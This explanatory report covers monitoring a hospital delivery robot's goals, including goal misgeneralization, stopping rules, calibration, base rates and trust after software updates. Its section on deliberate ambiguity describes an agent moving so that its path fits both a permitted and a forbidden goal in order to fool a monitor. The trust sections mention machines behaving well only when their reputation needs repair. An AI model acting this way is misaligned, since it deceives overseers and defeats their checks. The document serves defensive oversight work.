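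Another possible remedy is for the robot to ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, and this consistently improved their performance. But agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that their internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

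Internal evidence can also point to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the CoinRun network had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that estimated future reward relied on a location, while the part that chose actions followed a direction. A monitor that inferred the goal from the reward estimates could therefore be wrong about what was guiding the character.

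CoinRun is a simple game, so a result from it doesn't show how often robot controllers fail in this way. The tests by Grant and colleagues are closer to the delivery robot's case, though they don't demonstrate a wrongly learned goal. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed its instruction when the scene made the task obvious, so success on such tasks can't show whether a controller is following the instruction or the scene. A hospital should therefore test its robot in scenes that suit more than one assigned task.

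### Changing goals and habits

The robot's goal may change during a run, perhaps because an operator sends a new instruction. Suppose the robot drives 20 metres past the junction towards the pharmacy, then turns round and comes back five metres. A trip to the pharmacy would now include a detour of ten metres, while a trip to the laundry or the treatment room, both back through the junction, would include one of 40 metres. The calculation for the whole path therefore still gives the pharmacy a probability of almost 100%. The other two goals regain their starting probabilities only when the robot is back at the junction.

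The monitor can respond sooner by restarting the calculation where the robot turned round. After the same five metres, the probabilities would be 2.6% for the pharmacy, 87.6% for the laundry and 9.7% for the treatment room. But each restart discards earlier evidence, so a short reversal to let a bed pass could look like a new goal. The monitor could restart only after the robot has driven a few metres in the new direction, or immediately if the robot has received a new instruction.

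Some controllers may follow habits that no stable goal describes. For example, a robot may have learned to turn left whenever the corridor ahead is crowded, with no destination that explains the turn. Langosco and colleagues use a test that compares two explanations of a path:

P(path | agent) = Σ [ P(path | goal) × P(goal) ]

P(path | device) = Σ [ P(path | fixed rule) × P(fixed rule) ]

An agent here is a system that acts to achieve a goal, and a device is one that follows a rule without trying to maximise any reward. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable for an agent than for a device. This test also helps when a goal may be missing from the list, because the sum over possible goals can cover many of them without identifying the right one.

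Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a simple grid world. For complex environments, they discuss an agent model but consider it impractical because it would require training a new controller for every possible reward. A hospital could instead compare a few dozen goals with a few common habits. If "turn left when it is crowded" best predicted the robot's past movements, the monitor should use both that rule and simulations of the controller to forecast its route. Engineers could also block the service passage in simulation. A robot heading for the treatment room would look for another route, while one with only the habit might keep trying to turn left.

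Variety in training affects which of these problems is more likely. Langosco and colleagues note that networks trained with too little variety tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. More variety can make a controller capable enough to pursue a goal in new conditions, but it may pursue the wrong one if a misleading coincidence remains in training.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Goal recognition usually assumes that the agent doesn't know or care that anyone is watching. An agent that does know could act in a way that fits both a permitted goal and a forbidden one. The controller might learn to do this, or an attacker could introduce it through a software update. The likelihood formula relies on an assumption about how efficiently the agent moves, which a deliberately ambiguous agent violates. A low probability that the robot's goal is the treatment room would then give the hospital little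 reassurance.

Evidence from inside the controller may help, unless the attacker has tampered with that too. A safeguard that works whatever the robot's goal is would be more reliable. The robot can't enter the treatment room without going through the door, so a locked door protects the patient even if the monitor assigns a 99% probability to the pharmacy being the robot's goal.

### Motion that makes the goal clear

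A cooperative robot can move in a way that reveals its goal early. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. These properties can conflict. A robot arm reaching straight for one of two neighbouring bottles moves predictably, but for much of the reach an observer can't tell which bottle it is going for. Swinging wide of the other bottle makes the target clear sooner, but the path is less direct.

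To plan legible motion, a program needs a model of how the observer infers goals. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) models this inference using Bayes' rule with an exponential penalty for inefficient paths, much like the delivery robot's monitor. The program then adjusts the path to make the true goal more probable to the observer. It also limits the path's inefficiency, because the model becomes unreliable when the motion is too strange.

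Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with online volunteers who watched videos in which a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reached for one of two objects. The volunteers stopped the video when they thought they knew the target. Correct answers earned more points the earlier they came, and wrong answers earned none. The average score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two types of motion was statistically significant, but the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

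A further experiment, with 297 usable responses, used only the simulated point and varied how far its motion could depart from the most efficient path. The effect was larger, with the permitted departure explaining about 20% of the variation in scores. As the permitted departure increased, legibility improved at first, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. Their answers were more confident and more accurate with moderate exaggeration than with either none or the maximum. With the maximum, people were more likely to think that the point was going to neither of the two objects.

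People also disagreed about what counts as efficient for a robot. HERB's supposedly predictable reach matched their expectations no better than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different movement. This would be a problem on a ward, where nurses and visitors may interpret the same swerve differently. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) nevertheless reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared by a person and a robot, and increased people's trust and comfort.

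The delivery robot could move towards one side of the shared corridor ten metres before the junction, giving staff about ten seconds' more warning of its turn. The monitor would have to be designed not to classify this sideways movement as a detour. However, the program that plans the movement needs the goal as an input. If it uses the assigned task but the controller has learned a different goal, the robot may signal "pharmacy" and then turn towards the treatment room. Legible motion is therefore most useful for helping people work around a robot that is already pursuing the right goal, and is not reliable evidence that the goal is right.

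### Observers that look for evidence

The observer can also act to get better evidence. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, illustrate this with one sensor and an agent that has two possible destinations. The agent will probably trigger a sensor on a stretch of path that leads to both, but this reveals little about its goal. A sensor on the route to only one destination is more useful, and if the agent does not trigger it, that is evidence for the other destination. In the hospital, a camera in the shared corridor would confirm that the robot was moving, while one in the service passage would help to show where it was going.

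The program assigns a probability to every combination of the agent's position and goal. At each step, it predicts where the agent would move under each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from what the observer sees, even if the observer sees nothing. It adds up the probabilities across all positions to get the probability of each goal. The observer then chooses its next move.

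Zhang and colleagues compared four observers, each trying to identify which of three goals an agent was pursuing in a simulated grid. The observers could see only a small area in front of them, and the agent had hidden preferences that made its route look inefficient. Each column below covers 50 tasks and shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 50% at the end.

| Observer's behaviour | Small grid, starts near | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far |
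|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves randomly | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Moves towards the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans several moves ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The last two observers also used the improved probability calculation, while the first two ignored the times when they couldn't see the agent. The table therefore combines the effects of better movement and better inference. When Zhang and colleagues applied both calculations to the same observations, the improved one did better in every setting. Planning ahead helped little, and did much worse than the simple rule when the agent started far away on the large grid. The planner planned only about four steps ahead there, which was often too few to reach a sighting.

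These success rates include goals recognised just before the agent arrived, which may be too late for a warning. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the run remained when the true goal's probability reached 50% and stayed at or above it. For the observer that moved towards the agent's most likely position, an average of between 22% and 45% of the run remained, counting failures as zero. The tests assumed that the true goal was on the list and that the agent was unaware of the observer, so this form of active observation does not address missing goals or deliberate ambiguity.

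To assess risk, a hospital would need to change the observer's objective so that it chooses the check that best separates goals with different harms. The program instead chooses moves that are likely to increase the sum of the squared goal probabilities, which is highest when one goal is certain. After the robot's turn at the junction, this sum is 0.40. A check that revealed whether the robot was going to the pharmacy would raise it to 0.76 on average, while a check for the treatment room would raise it to 0.61. The program would therefore check for the pharmacy, although the treatment room accounts for 97% of the risk.

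The hospital can also change the building so that the robot's movements reveal more about its goal. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) on observers that modify the surroundings to make an agent reveal its goal earlier. In the junction example, the robot can reach the laundry through the service passage with a detour of only two metres, which makes the turn hard to interpret. If staff closed that connection, a robot going to the laundry would have to turn back, a detour of six metres. The same turn would then raise the probability of the treatment room to 29.1% instead of 15.9%. A robot going to the laundry would also have less reason to enter the passage, so fewer harmless runs would look suspicious.

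## How accurate a goal prediction must be for one decision

Closing the service passage's connection to the laundry would raise the probability that the robot's goal is the treatment room, as estimated after the turn, from 15.9% to 29.1%. This would change the hospital's decision if it stops the robot only above 20%, but not if it would already stop the robot at 15.9%. A prediction is accurate enough for a decision when its remaining error would not change that decision, so the accuracy required depends on the goal, the consequences of each choice and the time left to act.

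### When the robot should stop

Every stop costs the hospital something, such as a late delivery and a nurse's time. It saves something only if the run would otherwise have harmed somebody. The hospital should therefore stop the robot when

risk × cost of one harm > cost of one stop

or, dividing both sides by the cost of one harm, when

risk > cost of one stop / cost of one harm

Suppose one harm costs 10,000 times as much as one stop. The risk threshold is then 0.0001. With the harm figures from the junction example, 0.002 for the treatment room (C) and 0.00001 for the permitted destinations, the risk reaches this threshold when

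P(C) × 0.002 + (1 − P(C)) × 0.00001 = 0.0001

which gives a P(C) of about 4.5%. Three metres into the service passage, C has a probability of 15.9%, so the robot should stop. It should stop even though the laundry is the likeliest goal, at 52.5%, and the odds are more than five to one that the robot is going somewhere harmless.

Studies of goal recognition often report top-choice accuracy, the share of runs on which the goal with the highest probability is the true one. This is the wrong measure for deciding whether to stop the robot. The robot almost never goes to the treatment room, so a monitor that never gave that room a probability above 1% could predict the right destination on almost every run but would never stop the robot from going there.

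The threshold depends heavily on the relative cost of harm:

| Cost of one harm, in stops | Risk threshold | Stop when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 49.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.00033 | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 4.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 2.0% |

At a ratio of 3,000, the robot should continue after the turn, while at 20,000 it is close to stopping before it has done anything unusual. The hospital has to choose the ratio, preferably before an incident, because the sensor data can't determine which one is right.

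Once the hospital has chosen, the prediction can be rough. Any β (the robot's assumed efficiency) above about 0.17 per metre puts C over 4.5% after the turn, so the hospital doesn't need to know whether the right value is 0.5 or 2. An error in the harm figure is more serious. If the chance of harm in the treatment room is 2 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 1,000, the threshold for C rises to 47% and the robot should carry on. If it is 2 in 100, the threshold falls to 0.45%, and the robot should not have set out unless the treatment-room door was locked.

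The rule also assumes that stopping prevents all the harm and causes none. If a stop prevented only half the harm, the threshold for C would be 9.5%. A robot that halts in a corridor may also block a bed on its way to surgery, and the calculation should include any harm that causes.

### Calibration

Comparing a probability with a threshold makes sense only if the probability is calibrated. When a calibrated monitor assigns a 2% probability to the robot going to the treatment room, the robot goes there in 2% of those cases.

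An overconfident recogniser might report 2% for C on runs where the true frequency is 10%. The displayed risk would then be 0.00005, half the threshold, while the actual risk would be about 0.00021, twice the threshold, so the robot would carry on when it should stop. The recogniser's top-choice accuracy on those runs could still be as high as 90%. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) defines overconfidence as a classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers and treats it as independent of accuracy.

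To measure calibration, engineers sort past predictions into groups by stated probability, then compare the average stated probability in each group with how often the event happened. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

error = Σ [ share of predictions in the group × |average stated probability − observed frequency| ]

*ICMAPE* (2026), a paper on exploration by several software agents, compared the stated probabilities of its predictions with observed frequencies. It pooled the predictions from every step of 10,000 runs into ten groups by stated probability. In the group from 10% to 20%, the average stated probability was 14% and the observed frequency was 13%. No group was off by more than two percentage points, and the overall error was 0.0065.

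A hospital could use this method but would need narrower groups of predictions. About half of the predictions in *ICMAPE* fell between 0% and 10%, a range that includes the 4.5% threshold. Suppose a monitor predicted 2% for half the runs in a group and 8% for the other half, but the true rates were reversed. The average prediction would still match the average true rate, but the monitor would stop the safer runs and let the more dangerous ones continue.

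For problems with several possible answers, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the error using only the highest probability the classifier gives. After the turn at the junction, that definition would test the 52.5% for the laundry and ignore the 15.9% for the treatment room, so the hospital should calculate the error for C separately. Even checking only the highest probability improves on common practice in some fields. *Uncertainty-sensitive Activity Recognition* (2021) found that researchers usually validated human activity recognition programs only by the accuracy of their top choice, and that the confidence values of one such network were often wrong without correction.

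Engineers can correct the recogniser's stated probabilities after training. They keep some past runs out of the training data and use them to fit a function from stated to observed probabilities. A common choice is isotonic regression, which *RadProPoser* (2025) uses for estimates of human posture from radar. It fits a curve that never decreases, so it could turn the recogniser's 2% into 10% without changing the order of its predictions. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports that corrections made after training took little time to fit or to apply to predictions of drivers' lane changes.

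Adjusting predicted probabilities with a curve that never decreases can't correct predictions that are in the wrong order. *HB-PVI* (2026), a study of activity recognition, reports an extreme case. For one way of adapting a recogniser to a new user, the group with the highest predicted probability of harm, about 88%, had the lowest observed frequency, about 13%. Harm there seems to mean a worse recogniser, not an injury. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve of this kind, would give such predictions a single value that matches the average observed frequency but doesn't help decide which runs to stop.

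The hospital will struggle most to check calibration for the treatment room, because it has few runs there to count. It also loses evidence whenever it acts on a prediction, since staff never learn where a stopped robot would have gone. The hospital could have the monitor record its alarms for a period without acting on them, as Liu and colleagues did with ReAP on a physical arm, but it would have to keep the treatment room locked or empty during that time.

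### Rare goals and false alarms

The 2% starting probability for C was deliberately high. Suppose instead that the robot heads for the treatment room on 1 trip in 10,000, and that its monitor raises an alarm on 99% of those trips and on 1% of harmless ones. In a million trips, the monitor would detect 99 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless trips, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, would be correct.

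At fifty trips a day, staff would deal with a false alarm every two days and a correct one about twice a year. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, which is how often the harmful goal occurs. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct.

Stopping can be worthwhile even when fewer than half the alarms are correct, because the stopping rule requires only that C be over 4.5%. The table uses the same values for harms and stops as before, measures all harm and benefit in stops per million trips, and assumes that a stop prevents any harm the run would have caused.

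| False alarm rate | Alarms | Share correct | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 1.0% | 2,980 | −7,118 |
| 0.2% | 2,099 | 4.7% | 2,180 | 81 |
| 0.01% | 199 | 49.8% | 1,990 | 1,791 |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the hospital would do better to ignore the monitor than to stop the robot at every alarm. It could still respond to alarms with something less burdensome. If a glance at a corridor camera were a fifth as burdensome as a stop and prevented harm just as well, it would be worthwhile whenever C was over 0.5%, and C is about 1% after an alarm.

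The base rate also changes what the turn at the junction implies about the robot's goal. If the probability of C starts at 1 in 10,000 and the laundry's starting probability is raised to make up the difference, the same three metres in the service passage raise the probability of C only to 0.09%. It is then far more likely that the robot is going to the laundry by a slightly longer route. A monitor tuned on tests in which a third of the runs end in the treatment room would stop the robot here, and on an ordinary day nearly all of these stops would be mistaken.

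Published tests rarely have realistic base rates. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, averaged 0.80. Suppose both figures are 80%. If 46% of runs fail, as with the controller OpenVLA in those simulations, more than three quarters of alarms are correct. If 1 run in 10,000 fails, only about 1 alarm in 2,500 is correct. Liu and colleagues also averaged their main results over settings that nominally allow false alarms on 5% to 25% of successful runs. Those settings may suit a robot that often drops things, but even the strictest allows 500 times as many false alarms as the hospital could accept if half its alarms are to be correct.

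The lack of an alarm is also informative. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful trips and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises no alarm on 989,902 of the million trips, and one of those is harmful. The lack of an alarm therefore lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000. If the monitor detected only half the harmful trips, the probability would fall only to about 1 in 20,000, which is barely more reassuring than having no monitor. If an attacker had made the robot's movements look harmless, the lack of an alarm might provide no information about its goal.

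Everything here depends on the 99% detection rate, which the hospital can't measure on the ward. By the same rule as for harmless entries, showing 99% detection with 95% confidence takes about 300 harmful trips without a miss. If 1 trip in 10,000 is harmful, then at fifty trips a day that would take over 160 years. The rate has to come from simulated or staged runs instead, and it is reliable only to the extent that those runs resemble real trips.

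### Recognising the goal in time

A correct prediction is useless if the robot can no longer stop. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.75 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, about 1.9 metres in total. The treatment-room door is 30 metres past the junction, so the monitor must trigger a stop within the first 28.1 metres, or 18.7 seconds. If the monitor recognises the goal when the robot is one metre from the door, the robot will end up inside the room.

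Computing time adds to the delay, and every extra second uses up another 1.5 metres. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in a driving simulator. When the simulation ran at normal speed, a predictor that assumed constant velocity and took a millisecond led to a driving score of 0.753. A neural network called LaneGCN, which took 24 milliseconds, led to 0.637. Giving the predictors thirty times as long to compute reduced the gap from 0.116 to 0.019.

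Other responses have earlier deadlines than braking. If a nurse needs 12 seconds to reach the door, the call must come no later than eight seconds after the robot reaches the junction, when it has gone 12 metres. Predictions good enough for one deadline may be useless for the other. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used 2,958 recorded episodes to test whether programs that predict the results of actions could pick out the actions a robot arm had actually taken. One model, V-JEPA 2-AC, tended to pick out the true actions when predicting one step ahead but did little better than chance at ten steps. The recordings differed from its training data, which may account for some of the decline.

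Deadlines also affect when to apply the stopping rule. The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but the monitor can wait if the robot is 25 metres from its last safe braking point. Suppose the way to the laundry leaves the service passage 15 metres past the junction. If the robot turns off there, it was harmless and the hospital has avoided a needless stop. If it is still going straight at 20 metres, the detour to the laundry is 12 metres, C has risen to 97.8%, and the robot has eight metres left before the braking deadline. With good brakes and no danger in the passage itself, waiting is clearly better than stopping at 15.9%. A hospital that relies on the nurse can't wait, because her deadline comes before the laundry turning.

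Tests of recognisers should therefore count a detection only if it comes before the relevant deadline. In simulation, ReAP raised its first alarm about 40% of the way through a failed run on average, or eight seconds into a 20-second run. That would be early if the arm dropped a plate at fifteen seconds, but too late if it dropped the plate at five.

### Sets of goals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of goals instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true goal. For each of a number of past runs with known destinations, staff record the probability the monitor assigned to the true goal at a fixed point, such as three metres past the junction. They then choose a cut-off that this probability reached on 95% of those runs, with a small correction for the number of runs. On a new run, the set contains every goal whose probability at that point reaches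 the cut-off. If new runs resemble the old ones, the set will contain the true goal at least 95% of the time, even if the monitor's probabilities are badly calibrated.

However, the guarantee is an average over all trips and doesn't apply to each goal separately. Suppose the robot goes to the treatment room on 10 of 1,000 trips. The sets could miss the treatment room on all 10 and miss the true goal on 40 of the other 990 trips, and they would still include the true goal on 950 trips, which meets the 95% guarantee.

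This can easily happen at the junction. If the cut-off is 20%, the set after the turn contains the pharmacy and the laundry but omits the treatment room, which has a probability of 15.9%, even though the stopping rule would halt this run. A lower cut-off would include the treatment room, but the set would not show whether its probability was 5% or 50%.

The hospital could calculate a separate cut-off for the treatment room from past runs that ended there. A 95% guarantee for that goal needs at least 19 such runs. Collecting them would take 38 days if 1% of trips ended in the treatment room, and about ten years if 1 in 10,000 did. Simulated runs would be quicker to collect, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated robot.

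Engineers can also use conformal methods to set an alarm threshold from safe runs, which are plentiful. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for software agents that use tools such as file systems. The guarantee in such schemes limits false alarms on safe runs but does not limit missed dangers, which need a separate test. In recorded runs where danger built up over many steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. In a separate test where it guarded agents live, the safety rate was 72.9%. The two figures measure different things, but the second is closer to what a user would experience.

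### Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

Recent studies suggest that accuracy on recorded data is only weakly related to the quality of decisions unless the accuracy measure reflects the decision, which is why much of this arithmetic is needed. Nearly all of these studies concern planners or predictions of people's movements, so they apply to a robot's own goals only by analogy.

*HEIR* (2026) tested how well a robot planned when given different information about a person's intent. On one planning score, the robot got 65% with the true intent, 56% with intent predicted from the available views and the person's gaze, and 40% with no information about intent. On a second score, which measured completion, it got 42.8%, 42.7% and 39.9% respectively. Replacing the predicted intent with the true intent therefore raised the first score by nine points and the second by 0.1 points.

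Where the errors occur may explain such differences. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built predictive models for a simple grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added errors either to relevant facts, such as the key's position, or to irrelevant ones, such as the position of an object not involved in the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%. Small errors in position did not reduce success until they put the agent or the key in the wrong square, much as an error in P(C) does not change the decision until it moves the estimate across 4.5%.

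Average error can be misleading when monitoring rare goals. One of their models was trained on very few examples of the agent picking up the key, so it failed to predict that the agent would then be carrying it. Its average errors were small, yet the agent never reached the goal. Measuring error only on the relevant facts didn't solve the problem, because the trained model with the lowest such error succeeded 4% of the time. The researchers recommend checking errors at the critical events. For the delivery robot, that means reporting results for runs to the treatment room separately, however few there are.

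*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared planners' scores on recorded traffic with their driving in simulation. The average distance between planned and recorded paths was a poor guide to the driving score, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, which could easily be chance. A score that penalised collisions and leaving the road, and rewarded progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Both samples are small and were assembled from other papers. The planner with the best record on collisions came fifth in the driving test, which penalises slow driving. Every such test depends on a judgement about how much caution is worth, as does the hospital's ratio of 10,000.

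How a planner uses predictions can matter more than their accuracy. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors of other road users' movements with two planners in 50 simulated scenes. One planner considered only the likeliest forecast and collided in 10% to 18% of scenes, depending on the predictor. The other prepared for several forecasts and collided in 2% to 8%. With perfect forecasts, the first planner still collided in 12% of scenes and the second in 2%. The predictor that led to the best driving ranked fifth for accuracy. That ranking is uncertain because, with 50 scenes, 2% is a single collision. The more careful planner also drove somewhat slower. Still, the gap between the planners is good evidence for accounting for the treatment room even when the laundry is the more probable goal.

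Another weakness of recorded data is that nobody in a recording reacts to the robot. Tran and colleagues found no significant link between a predictor's average error on a fixed dataset and driving performance, but they found a strong link when they measured the error during the drive. They attribute 70% to 77% of the discrepancy, depending on the planner, to how the car's behaviour changes what others do. A delivery robot's monitor would face the same problem if stopping the robot changed how it or the people around it behaved afterwards.

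Experiments with physical robots are scarcer, and their results are mixed. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), a robot crossed a small room among one to three people. When people walked normally, a neural network predicted their positions with an average error of 26 centimetres, compared with 39 when assuming constant velocity, but the robot was not significantly safer or faster. With only 10 or 20 trials per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In an earlier experiment with a robot and five people, *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) found an improvement, and no collisions, when the forecasts took account of what the robot was about to do. That change to the forecasts was directly relevant to the robot's choice of action.

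Tests based on decisions remain uncommon. *LMR* (2023) explains that they are complicated to build and tie the result to one planner. This objection is fair when researchers want to compare predictors in general, but a hospital has only one robot and one stopping rule to test. It can run recorded and simulated trips through the monitor, apply the rule before each deadline, and add up the losses from the stops and from the harm they failed to prevent. It should then repeat the simulated trips with the robot actually stopping, because a robot that restarts halfway down the service passage may do something that isn't in any of the recordings.

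## From goal predictions to trust in a robot

A stopping rule tells staff what to do during a single run. The hospital must also decide how far to rely on the robot over the coming months, such as whether to let it work at night when nobody is in the corridor. A mistake about one run causes a late delivery or, at worst, one incident, but a mistake about reliance affects every run until somebody notices. A few metres of movement may be enough to justify a stop, whereas the decision about reliance requires a record of many runs, reports from elsewhere, and a check that the robot still runs the same software as when the record was made.

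### Competence and willingness

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed an influential theory of this kind of reliance. In their theory, people trust an agent to achieve something in particular, and they believe that it can do it (competence) and that it will (willingness). The person must also need the agent, or at least be better off relying on it. The hospital doesn't need its robot, since a porter could carry the medicines, but it is better off with it. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study of language models, still takes its definition of trust from this theory.

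For a robot, willingness can mean that its goal matches its assigned task, so goal prediction is mainly evidence about willingness. Goal probabilities can't be used to detect defects such as a dragging wheel, a loose load or a scanner that misses people in dark clothing. A robot could have all three while a monitor correctly gives a 99.9% probability that its goal is the pharmacy.

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a single probability because the right precaution depends on which belief is in doubt. Suppose two robots each fail on 1% of runs, one by dropping boxes and the other by taking them to the wrong room. Straps would help only with the dropped boxes, and a locked door only with the wrong room.

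Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, calculate the two beliefs separately. To measure competence, they take the available intention that gives the agent the best chance of completing the task. To measure willingness, which they call disposition, they take the worst intention the agent may adopt. They then average each result over the states the observer thinks possible.

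Suppose the delivery robot succeeds 99% of the time if it intends to go to the pharmacy and never succeeds otherwise. If it may still adopt any of the three destinations, trust in its competence is 99% and trust in its disposition is zero. Weighting the destinations by their starting probabilities would give 79%. Disposition trust stays at zero even if the chance that the robot adopts the treatment room as its goal is one in a million. This measure therefore has the same drawback as always assuming the worst goal, but it suits harms that the hospital wants to rule out completely.

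Huang and Kwiatkowska use an example of trust between people to show why willingness must be measured separately from ability. Alice can invest $10 with Bob, who can turn their combined $15 into $40 and then either share it equally or keep it all. Bob is certainly able to share. Standard economic reasoning predicts that he won't and that Alice will therefore keep her money, yet most people in experiments invest. In Huang and Kwiatkowska's explanation, Alice's trust in Bob's willingness rises each time he shares, and she invests only when it reaches a threshold such as 70%. They define a formal language and prove results about how hard its statements are to check, but they did not test it on robots.

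### Direct experience and reputation

Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, distinguishes direct trust, which comes from an observer's own past and present dealings with a machine, from indirect trust, which comes from the machine's reputation. The observer learns that reputation from peers it already trusts or from an authority that keeps the records. It then combines the two kinds of trust and adjusts for the situation, including how vulnerable the observer is and whether anyone could repair the harm. A hospital might accept a robot's record as good enough for carrying linen but not blood samples.

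A drone builds direct trust in another drone by checking it against its declared digital twin. Iqbal and colleagues treat a match as a sign of honesty. In Buhnova's version, the observing drone can also report a deviation to the authority. The authority then lowers the other drone's reputation and may monitor it more closely or restrict what it can do. Buhnova recommends adapting such restrictions to the case because the authority may have misjudged the machine. For example, the authority might ban the delivery robot from one corridor instead of withdrawing it from service.

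The hospital has to be careful about what it counts as good experience, because trust in a robot can grow without the robot becoming more trustworthy. In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha had a simulated ground vehicle estimate an operator's trust from how often the operator interrupted it. Each completed command raised the score and each interruption lowered it, with more weight on serious problems. The vehicle kept a way of driving once its score reached 5 and tried another if the score fell to −5. With a simulated operator who cared about speed and usually ignored collisions, the vehicle sometimes settled on a clearance of only 0.1 metres from obstacles. With one who cared about safety, it never settled on less than 0.4 metres. Similarly, a lack of complaints from a busy ward may show only that deliveries arrive on time.

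Reputation is useful when the hospital has no experience of the robot, but it can be manipulated. Buhnova lists attacks in which a group praises a bad machine or disparages a good one, and others in which a machine behaves well only when its reputation needs repair. Honest reports can also mislead. If five hospitals all repeat figures from the supplier's log, their reports count as only one piece of evidence. The robots at those hospitals may also never have passed an open treatment-room door.

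### What 200 clean trips show

Suppose staff have checked 200 trips and the robot complied with its assigned route on all of them. If the hospital starts by treating every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives

estimated compliance rate = (compliant trips + 1) / (all trips + 2)

which is 201/202, or about 99.5%. The 95% upper bound on the deviation rate is

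1 − 0.05^(1 / (compliant trips + 1))

or about 1.5%. At fifty trips a day, the robot would have earned this record in four days, and a 1.5% deviation rate would mean three deviations in the next four.

The record is even less informative about rare goals. A robot that heads for the treatment room on 1 trip in 10,000 has a 98% chance of completing 200 trips without doing so. One that goes there ten times as often still has an 82% chance, so 200 clean trips hardly help to distinguish the two robots. The hospital would need about 30,000 clean trips, which would take 600 days, to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000.

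If the robot deviates on the next trip, its estimated compliance rate falls only to 99.0%, whether it took a longer route to the laundry or drove into the treatment room during an operation. The hospital should therefore count each kind of deviation separately and suspend the robot after a single entry into the treatment room, regardless of its average compliance rate. The formula also assumes that every trip has the same chance of a deviation. Two hundred trips on quiet mornings are weak evidence of how the robot will behave in a crowded corridor at noon, and no evidence of whether an attacker plans to make it deviate on a chosen date.

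### After a software update

An update can suddenly change the deviation rate, which was assumed to be constant. If the update replaces the controller, the 200 trips were made under a program that no longer runs the robot. Floyd and colleagues' vehicle therefore calculates trust only from commands issued since it last changed its behaviour. If the hospital restarted its trip count completely, the upper bound on the deviation rate would rise from 1.5% back to 95%.

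That may be too strict for a small correction. The hospital could instead count each old trip as a tenth of a trip. The estimated compliance rate would then be 95.5%, with an upper bound of about 13% on the deviation rate. But a tenth is arbitrary unless the hospital has seen how much earlier updates changed the robot's behaviour. A supplier may also describe an update as small without knowing its effects. Evidence about brakes and motors can remain more reliable after a software change than evidence about goals, so the hospital should separate the two.

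Restarting the record also erases a misbehaving robot's history. Buhnova describes a "whitewashing" attack, in which a machine leaves a network and rejoins it to lose its bad reputation. An update should therefore remove the trust earned from clean trips but not the suspicion raised by unexplained deviations. She also recommends that a vehicle build trust in an update gradually before letting it control critical driving functions. The hospital could feed recorded sensor data to the new controller while the old one drives, then let the new one make deliveries with the treatment room locked. The recorded data would show whether the new controller chooses differently at the junction, but not what it would do after that choice.

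### When watching costs more than it saves

Staff time limits how much of this record the hospital can collect. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) analysed the problem as a game between a supervisor and a robot that delivers coffee and a parcel. The robot can carry them in two trips, which every supervisor accepts, or together on one tray. A single trip is less work for the robot, but some supervisors consider it unsafe because the coffee may spill on the parcel. The supervisor can check the plan in advance, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither.

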